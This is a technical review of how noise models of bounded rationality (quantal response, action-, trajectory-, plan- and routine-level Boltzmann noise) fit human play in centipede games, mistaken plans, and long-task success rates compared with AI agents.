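McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, moved the noise to individual decisions. In their *agent quantal response equilibrium*, a player applies softmax at every turn and values each move by its expected payoff, taking into account everyone's later errors. With one player, this is the same as the noise-aware model.

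In a one-person task with certain outcomes, each plan produces one trajectory, so noise over plans is the same as trajectory-level noise if exactly one plan produces each trajectory. Against an opponent, players in the plan-level model average each plan's payoff over what the opponent might do, so the model avoids the product formula's overestimate of the chance of lucky outcomes.

The noise models distinguish between choosing move by move and choosing a plan, while standard game theory treats the two as the same game. One reason for the difference is that the number of options changes. In a six-stage centipede game, each player has three turns. At beta = 0, someone choosing move by move takes at the first turn with probability 1/2. A *reduced plan* states only when to take, if ever, so there are four reduced plans, and someone who picks one at random takes at the first turn with probability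 1/4. A *full plan* specifies a move for all three turns, including turns that the player's own earlier move rules out. Four of the eight full plans begin with taking, so the probability is again 1/2.

The number of options can distort predictions even without an opponent, as when the model predicted that most drivers would avoid the expressway because of the 70 slow routes. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) mentions pathological behavior in one-player settings as a flaw of quantal response equilibrium, and replaces that equilibrium with a model in which rationality can vary from stage to stage.

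The models also differ because a late mistake has a smaller expected loss when a player plans ahead, as Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. Suppose beta is 1.7 per dollar in the four-stage game. Passing at the last stage costs Ben $1.60, so if he decides when he gets there, he passes 6.2% of the time. If he plans ahead, he multiplies that loss by the chance that the game reaches the last stage. If Ann passes twice in 24% of games, the expected loss is 38 cents, and among his plans that reach the last stage, 34% have him pass there. In effect, planning ahead multiplies beta at the last stage by the probability of getting there.

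The same thing can happen to a driver whose road is closed one morning in a hundred. If the wrong detour takes ten minutes longer than the right one, choosing it in advance adds 0.1 minutes to the expected travel time. At beta = 1, a driver who chooses a detour before leaving home picks the wrong one 47.5% of the time, while a driver who chooses at the barrier picks it about once in 22,000 closures.

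### Fitting both models to the same moves

In an erratum, McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) reprint their estimates of the agent model for the 1992 games. The table compares the agent model's predictions with those of a model with noise over reduced plans, which were calculated for this report from the same data as an illustration. Each model has one free parameter, beta, set to fit the four-stage game.

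| Stage | Times reached | Took, observed | Noise over moves (beta 1.70) | Noise over plans (beta 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7.1% | 24.6% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 261 | 38.3% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 161 | 64.4% | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 57 | 75.4% | 93.8% | 60.0% |

Noise over moves fits better than noise over plans, with a log-likelihood of −425 compared with about −438. In a six-stage version of the game, the log-likelihoods are about −534 and −537, a difference too small to mean much. People also played repeatedly, so their decisions are not independent, and even the larger difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

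Neither model fits the last stage well. Of the 57 people who reached it, 14 passed, whereas the model with noise over moves predicts three or four and the model with noise over plans predicts about 23. Some of the 14 may have been generous, since passing there costs Ben $1.60 but gives Ann an extra $5.60. McKelvey and Palfrey conclude that their model can explain behavior that researchers had attributed to altruism. That explanation is weakest at the last stage, because Ben has no later moves to wait for.

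The fitted beta of the agent model falls from 1.70 in the four-stage game to 0.61 in the six-stage game. A researcher who kept the first value would overestimate how precisely people choose in the longer game. The drop may be due to larger payoffs rather than length, because the largest prize is four times as big in the six-stage game, and multiplying all payoffs by four in a softmax has the same effect as multiplying beta by four. Goeree and colleagues avoid this scale dependence with a rule based on ratios of payoffs instead of differences. With one setting for both games, the rule reproduces the rise in taking from stage to stage but makes it too gradual.

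### The same games, presented in three ways

Hu and colleagues had 192 people play six centipede games of six stages each, choosing move by move, by full plan and by reduced plan. They played for points worth two cents each. In two of the games, the larger and smaller sums at stake both grew by a fixed amount with each pass, and in another two both sums doubled. In the remaining two, the sums always totaled 500 points, and the smaller one shrank with each pass.

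To compare the methods, the researchers took each pair of people who had played each other move by move, matched their plans, and worked out at which stage those plans would have ended the game. The table gives the average final stage, counting a game in which nobody took as 7.

| Game | Move by move | Full plan | Reduced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums grow by 50 points | 4.60 | 4.31 | 4.91 |
| Sums grow by 80 points | 5.40 | 5.49 | 5.38 |
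| Sums double, larger is 2.5 times the smaller | 5.37 | 5.34 | 5.39 |
| Sums double, larger is 4 times the smaller | 4.65 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Total fixed, smaller sum shrinks by 60% | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Total fixed, smaller sum shrinks by 20% | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| All games | 3.859 | 3.861 | 4.002 |

The three methods differed significantly overall (p = 0.005 on a Friedman test, which compares repeated measurements of the same pairs). Games ended later with reduced plans, as counting options predicts, but only by about 0.14 of a stage. The effect was clearest in the last of the six games, where the first mover took immediately 36.5% of the time in both move-by-move and full-plan play, but 20.8% of the time with reduced plans. Move-by-move and full-plan play differed significantly only in the game where the smaller sum shrinks by 60%.

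Everyone played move by move last, because only that method reveals how a game turns out, so practice could explain part of the difference. However, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, gave each method to different people. Behavior differed in two of their four games, and in both, people again stopped earlier when they chose move by move. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson, in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, also found that people chose different strategies in equivalent games presented in different forms. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the agent model's predictions match some of those differences.

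The evidence from other kinds of games is mixed. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 comparisons between choosing move by move and planning in advance. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. People tended to punish less when they planned in advance. In one game where punishing was cheap, 42% of people punished a selfish move after seeing it, but nobody chose to punish it when planning in advance. A difference like this may come from anger, which changes what a person wants at that moment, rather than from noise.

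### Whose noise moves the stopping point?

The centipede results support the effect of counting options better than the claim that late mistakes seem less serious in advance. If that second effect were large, people should plan to pass at the last stage more often than they pass on reaching it. But based on the stopping points that Hu and colleagues report, 41% of the games that reached the last stage ended in a pass when people chose move by move, compared with 37% for full plans and 32% for reduced plans. These differences could be due to chance, and generosity makes them harder to interpret. In the game where the sums grow by 80 points, a second mover who passed at the last stage gave up only 20 points and gave the first mover 180 more.

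Beliefs about the opponent could also produce the shift, even if a player's own errors stayed the same. Hu and colleagues designed their experiment around a model of limited strategic reasoning, in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and everyone else believes that their opponents are less sophisticated than they are. A random opponent who picks among reduced plans tends to take later, so even a player who never makes a mistake would stop later, because passing for longer earns more.

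The researchers fitted three models to all the choices:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Noise and limited reasoning | −3927 |
| Noise only (agent quantal response) | −3986 |
| Limited reasoning only | −4270 |

Removing the noise from the combined model worsens the fit by 343 units, compared with 59 for removing the limited reasoning. For full plans, the noise-only model fits almost as well as the combined one. So noise accounts for much more of the behavior than limited reasoning does.

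The noise-only model puts the noise on moves when people choose moves and on plans when they choose plans, so these figures don't show whether noise over moves or noise over plans is the better model. The fitted beta is similar for moves (0.013 per point), full plans (0.019) and reduced plans (0.015). With these values, the model predicts that people will choose the better of two options 100 points apart 79%, 87% and 82% of the time. This is some evidence that the noise applies to whatever decision a person faces, whether a single move or a plan.

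The size of the shift is harder to predict than its direction. Before the main experiment, Hu and colleagues used a pilot with 16 people and the limited-reasoning model to choose three games that should show a large effect and three that should show a small one. The effect was no larger in the first three than in the other three. When they added noise to the model and refitted it to the pilot data, it predicted a large effect in two different games. In those two, reduced plans ended later than move-by-move play by 0.31 of a stage on average, compared with 0.06 in the other four. However, they tried this model only after the original prediction had failed, and it predicted much larger shifts than they observed.

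An experimenter could remove the confounding effect of beliefs by replacing the opponent with a computer that takes with a known probability at each stage. People would then face the same uncertainty with every method, so different guesses about how an opponent chooses could not explain any remaining shift.

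## Evidence from planning mistakes, and models that put noise between the two levels

In the centipede games, the noise seemed to apply to whatever people had to decide, whether a single move or a plan. But a person can choose a bad plan and then carry it out without error. Someone who leaves home without their keys may still walk to the bus stop without trouble.

Independent slips are scattered, and a person who slips usually gets back on course at the next step. A faulty plan produces a run of actions that fit together and end at a locked door or in a long walk back. In both Boltzmann models, even the one that draws a whole trajectory at random, the next step depends only on the person's current state. Someone who has just walked three blocks away from their keys is therefore as likely to turn around as anyone else without keys at the same spot.

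### How people read a mistaken plan

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people animations of an agent trying to collect one of three colored gems in a maze. Locked doors block some of the gems, and each key works only once. In one animation, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door before collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 people in the analysis became sure the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, though they could see that it would never get there. At the same moment, the action-level model gave the red gem a lower probability and shifted toward the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

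The model does this because it scores the move by its true consequences. Suppose opening the door is 20 units worse than the best alternative for an agent that wants the red gem, but only 2 units worse for one that wants the yellow gem. At beta = 1, the first agent opens the door about twice in a billion tries and the second 11.9% of the time. That one move therefore favors the yellow gem by about 58 million to 1. The trajectory-level model has much the same problem, because every trajectory that wastes the key ends without the red gem.

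At beta = 0.125, the odds from the same move fall to about 6 to 1. This value fit the mazes best and was the lowest that Alanqary and colleagues tried. But each step carries a penalty of 1 unit, so at this beta an agent in a corridor steps forward rather than back only 56% of the time. The model can allow for a disastrous move only when beta is so low that all movement is nearly random.

Alanqary and colleagues' own model separates planning from acting. The agent draws a random search budget, looks for a plan within it, and follows that plan to its end. The search is noisy because it uses a softmax to choose which position to explore next. It also relies on a rough estimate of distance that ignores locked doors. When acting, the agent has a small fixed chance of doing something other than what it planned. Across 16 animations, the model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments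 at r = 0.87.

A second experiment, in which an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, gave r = 0.86. Here the model also allowed the agent to confuse its goal with a similar one. When the agent built "paer", people correctly inferred that it meant "pear". The action-level model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The action-level model did slightly better than the full model on maze animations in which the agent took only a few false steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, so the mistakes looked much like slips.

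These correlations measure how people interpret others' mistakes rather than how they make their own. The researchers designed the animations and decided how often each kind of error appeared. People may have learned from experience what human errors look like, which would make their judgments indirect evidence, but the experiment did not check this. Participants were also poor at describing what they saw, and in the block task they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

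### Errors that depend on how far ahead one must look

In both Boltzmann models, the chance of an error depends on the returns that follow, regardless of how hard they are to work out. Suppose one of two roads leads to a dead end that would cost a driver ten minutes. Under action-level noise, the driver is equally likely to take that road whether the dead end is around the corner or eight junctions away. Under trajectory-level noise, the number of onward routes also matters, but the distance itself does not. A driver who plans three junctions ahead would avoid the nearby dead end but fail to foresee the distant one.

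Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, build this limit into the noise model. Each person has a hidden planning budget, such as the number of steps they search ahead, and the learner averages over the possible budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | reward, budget)

The learner estimates the budgets and the reward together. This adds little computation, because a search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth.

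The table shows how often the budget model and its baseline predicted correctly. They predicted the next move in the mazes and in chess, and which of three colors a speaker was describing to a partner in the color task.

| Task | Who acted | Planning budget | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colors, fitted by player skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colors, fitted by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5% |
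| Chess, fitted by player rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |

Jacob and colleagues generated the maze agents with the budget model itself, so the large gain in the mazes is not evidence about people. The Boltzmann baseline was also weak. It values a step by the best exit the agent could still reach, regardless of distance. If the agent can turn back, every direction has the same value, so the baseline predicts a random move. With four directions open, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

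The color task compares the budget model with Boltzmann noise on human data, and the two perform about equally well. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner will understand a description. Each description is a single choice, so the result has little bearing on long tasks. In chess, the baseline varies a setting that controls how a search program explores possible moves, rather than an inverse temperature, so that result doesn't test Boltzmann noise.

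The inferred budgets are more informative than the accuracy scores. In chess, they are larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents, and in games that allow more time. We would expect this if the budget measures how far people plan. However, the baseline's search setting shows a similar but weaker trend, and a beta fitted separately to each group might show one too.

A person who can do only a limited amount of planning plans the first few steps well and guesses the rest. The driver in the best Google Maps model does the opposite, choosing noisily at first and perfectly afterwards.

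### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, found that trajectory-level noise predicted people's moves in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* no better than chance. They argue this is because people's errors persist over time, while the model, like action-level noise, makes a fresh draw each time a person returns to a situation.

They apply the exponential to policies instead:

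P(policy) ∝ exp(beta × expected return of the policy)

A person draws a policy once and keeps it, so each action the learner sees helps predict later ones. The formula uses the expected return, so unlike the product formula, it does not overweight lucky outcomes.

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads every morning, and the main road is one unit better than the back street. At beta = 1, both Boltzmann models predict a 26.9% chance of the back street every morning. In the policy model, the driver has a fixed but unknown tendency to take the back street. Laidlaw and Dragan give a higher starting weight to people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. With the setting they used in *Overcooked*, and counting the return per trip, the model starts with a 33.0% chance of the back street. After the driver takes it one morning, the predicted chance that they take it the next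 morning rises to 79.4%, and after four such mornings it rises to 94.5%.

This also changes what a learner infers about reward. When the driver took the back street ten mornings in a row, wrongly believing that the main road was closed, a learner that assumed independent noise favored the wrong reward by about 22,000 to 1. A learner that assumes noise on the policy favors it by 2.0 to 1 after the first morning and only 2.6 to 1 after the tenth.

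But this caution also leaves the learner almost as unsure about a driver who really does prefer the back street, because that driver produces the same record. At beta = 1, the odds cannot exceed 2.7 to 1, however many identical mornings the learner observes. The learner has to see the driver in other situations to tell a habit from a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan tested only predictions and cooperation with a known reward, and left reward learning to later work.

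### Noise over routines

People also break tasks into routines that are longer than a single action but shorter than a complete plan. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes this person considered every option may conclude that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

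Reinforcement learning researchers call such a routine an *option*. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Cundy and Filan put the softmax on the choice of option:

P(option o in state s) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, o))

Here Q includes the effect of the person's later errors, as in the noise-aware model. Single actions count as options that last one step. Longer options either follow a fixed course or have their own, higher beta, because people usually carry out a practiced routine more reliably than they choose which routine to use.

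A learner sees the actions but not the options behind them. Three steps north could be three separate choices or part of a single decision to drive to work. The learner therefore adds up the probabilities of every option sequence that could have produced the record:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(option sequence | reward) × P(actions | option sequence)

The number of sequences can grow exponentially, which limits the method to fairly small problems.

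Routines also make errors accumulate more slowly. In the plain chain, where any wrong step ends the task, a person with action-level noise and a beta of 5 finishes a hundred steps 51.1% of the time. If the person instead performs ten steps at a time as a single routine that never fails once started, a hundred steps require only ten decisions, and the chance of finishing rises to 93.5%. For a thousand steps, it rises from 0.12% to 51.1%. The chance of finishing still declines exponentially, but with the number of routines rather than the number of steps.

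Cundy and Filan first tested the model on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver has a routine for getting to a workplace next to a landmark, and sometimes reaches the landmark by going to the workplace first. A learner that assumed step-by-step noise gave the true reward less and less probability as it saw more trips, while a learner given the driver's routines kept favoring the true reward. Even a learner with only a prior over possible routines gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for the step-by-step learner. Because the simulated driver did use routines, this test shows how much ignoring them can distort the inferred reward, but not whether people use them.

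Their human data come from *Wikispeedia*, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given the first few clicks, a model had to pick the player's target from two articles equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. The noise-aware model without routines was right 62% of the time on average, and adding routines for reaching frequently visited pages raised this to 66%. The best fit used about 150 such pages. The five most common were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. The inverse temperature was 0.4 for choosing an option and 3.0 within a routine.

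The gain is modest but comes from real behavior on a multi-step task. An alternative explanation is that pages such as United States have many useful links. A model with trajectory-level noise would also predict that players favor pages with many onward routes, and Cundy and Filan did not test that model. They also excluded every game in which a player used the browser's back button, and players probably noticed and undid mistakes most often in those games.

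### One temperature for the plan, another for carrying it out

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* separates the choice of a plan from its execution. A plan here is a list of high-level steps, such as picking up a mug and putting it on a coaster, and many different arm movements can carry it out. Given a plan, the probability of a movement is

P(trajectory | plan) ∝ q(trajectory) × exp(−beta_traj × cost),

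where cost is negative reward and q is how often a planning program proposes that movement. Movements that are impossible or don't achieve the goal get a probability of zero. The plan's own cost, which physicists would call its free energy, combines the costs of all the proposed movements:

F(plan) = −(1/beta_traj) × log(average of exp(−beta_traj × cost))

Failed movements count as zero in this average. A second softmax then chooses the plan:

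P(plan) ∝ exp(−beta_plan × F(plan))

If the two inverse temperatures are equal, the formulas combine into a single trajectory-level model with q as its baseline. If beta_traj is very large, execution is nearly perfect and F is the cost of the best movement. The choice of plan is then a softmax over the best achievable returns, as at the first step of the action-level model. Because F averages over movements, a plan is no more likely to be chosen for having many equally good movements, but it is less likely to be chosen if few of the proposed movements are good.

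Suppose a person can reach straight for the coaster or go around an obstacle. Only one in ten of the proposed direct movements avoids a collision, and each of those has a cost of 1. Every movement around the obstacle works and has a cost of 2. If both inverse temperatures are 1, the direct plan has a free energy of 3.30 and the person chooses it 21.4% of the time. If beta_traj rises to 5 while beta_plan stays at 1, the plan's free energy falls to 1.46 and the person chooses it 63.2% of the time. Someone with a steadier hand is more willing to try the direct reach even if they are no better at choosing plans, and a model with a single beta cannot separate these two abilities.

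In the paper's experiments, a robot has to infer the goal of a task from one to three human demonstrations and then achieve it in a new scene. A vision-language model proposes possible goals as short programs, and the noise model scores how sensible the demonstrations would be under each goal. On 25 spatial tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, this method succeeded 58.9% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22.4% without scoring. On four longer tasks demonstrated with a real robot arm, the inferred programs produced the right behavior in new scenes 57% of the time, compared with 10% without scoring. Both comparisons remove the noise model altogether, so they show that scoring demonstrations helps but don't test whether two temperatures work better than one.

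This model also cannot explain the agent that wasted its key. It assigns zero probability to a demonstration under any goal the demonstration fails to achieve, so the learner would rule out the red gem as the goal. The model allows inefficient plans and clumsy movements only if they eventually succeed. Alanqary and colleagues can explain the failure because their agent chooses a plan based on what it expects to happen, and that expectation may be wrong.

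### Do human errors pile up on long tasks?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined how success falls with task length. The data came from METR, a research organization that compares AI agents with people on software and reasoning tasks. The simplest model has a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far. Action-level noise predicts a constant hazard rate in the plain chain, and Ord found that a constant rate fitted the AI agents' results fairly well.

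Human success fell more slowly. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant hazard rate predicts 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at twelve, but these figures understate how far people exceeded the constant-rate prediction. Under a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which gives 6.25% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve.

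Trajectory-level noise predicts a slower decline. In the plain chain, the chance of finishing T steps is exp(beta) / (exp(beta) + T), so a task eight times as long as the one people finish half the time still has a one in nine success rate. The table compares both predictions with a *Weibull curve*, which lets the hazard rate change over time. A shape of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower shape means a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Hamilton's fit, which gave a shape of about 0.37 for people. All three columns start from a 50% success rate at an hour and a half.

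| Task length | Action-level noise | Trajectory-level noise | Weibull curve, shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 6.3% | 20% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 22% |

People did better on the longest tasks than either noise model predicts, and the trajectory-level model comes closer. But real tasks are not plain chains, and Ord offers two other explanations for the slow decline in performance.

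One is that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. If a person with action-level noise and a beta of 5 immediately repairs nine mistakes in ten, the task length at which they succeed half the time grows from 103 steps to about 1,035, but the decline is still exponential. The shape of the curve changes if mistakes can be found later, because a longer task gives people more time to notice early mistakes. If the same person makes mistakes on 0.67% of steps and has a 1% chance per step of finding each uncorrected mistake, their chance of finishing with no mistakes left is about 94% for ten steps, 66% for a hundred and 51% for a thousand, and barely falls after that.

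Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan argued in 2002 that people correct a deviation in their movement only when it threatens the goal. For example, a hand reaching for a cup may take a slightly different path each time and still arrive at the handle. Both Boltzmann models allow for this, because a person has no reason to return to the original path if the new one is just as good. The finding is evidence against the idea that people choose a complete movement in advance and carry it out without looking, but the trajectory-level formula also fits someone who chooses step by step.

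Ord's other explanation is that the human data mix people of different ability. Suppose each participant has a constant hazard rate that gives half of them a 50% chance of lasting 25 minutes and the other half a 50% chance of lasting twelve hours. Together they succeed at 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and 25% of those that take twelve hours. The average failure rate falls as a task goes on because the weaker participants tend to fail early, although nobody becomes more careful.

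Zhao proves that a success curve alone cannot rule out a mix of people with different constant failure rates. Mixing constant hazard rates can produce a family of curves with falling hazard rates, including the trajectory-level curve for the plain chain. If people have action-level noise, and their failure rates per step follow an exponential distribution with mean exp(−beta), their combined success rate is exactly exp(beta) / (exp(beta) + T). So even if the human data had matched the trajectory-level column perfectly, they could have come from people whose errors were independent.

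The human data are also less reliable than the AI data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post that relies on METR's human results, acknowledges that METR has generally put little emphasis on them.

Repeated attempts could separate the two explanations. Zhao developed this test for AI agents, but it also applies to people. Suppose tasks are long enough that half of all attempts succeed. If everyone has the same trajectory-level noise, two attempts by one person both succeed 25% of the time. If people have action-level noise with the mix of failure rates described above, both succeed 33% of the time, because someone who succeeds once is probably more reliable than most. People learn from a first attempt, so the second would have to be at a different task of the same length and difficulty.
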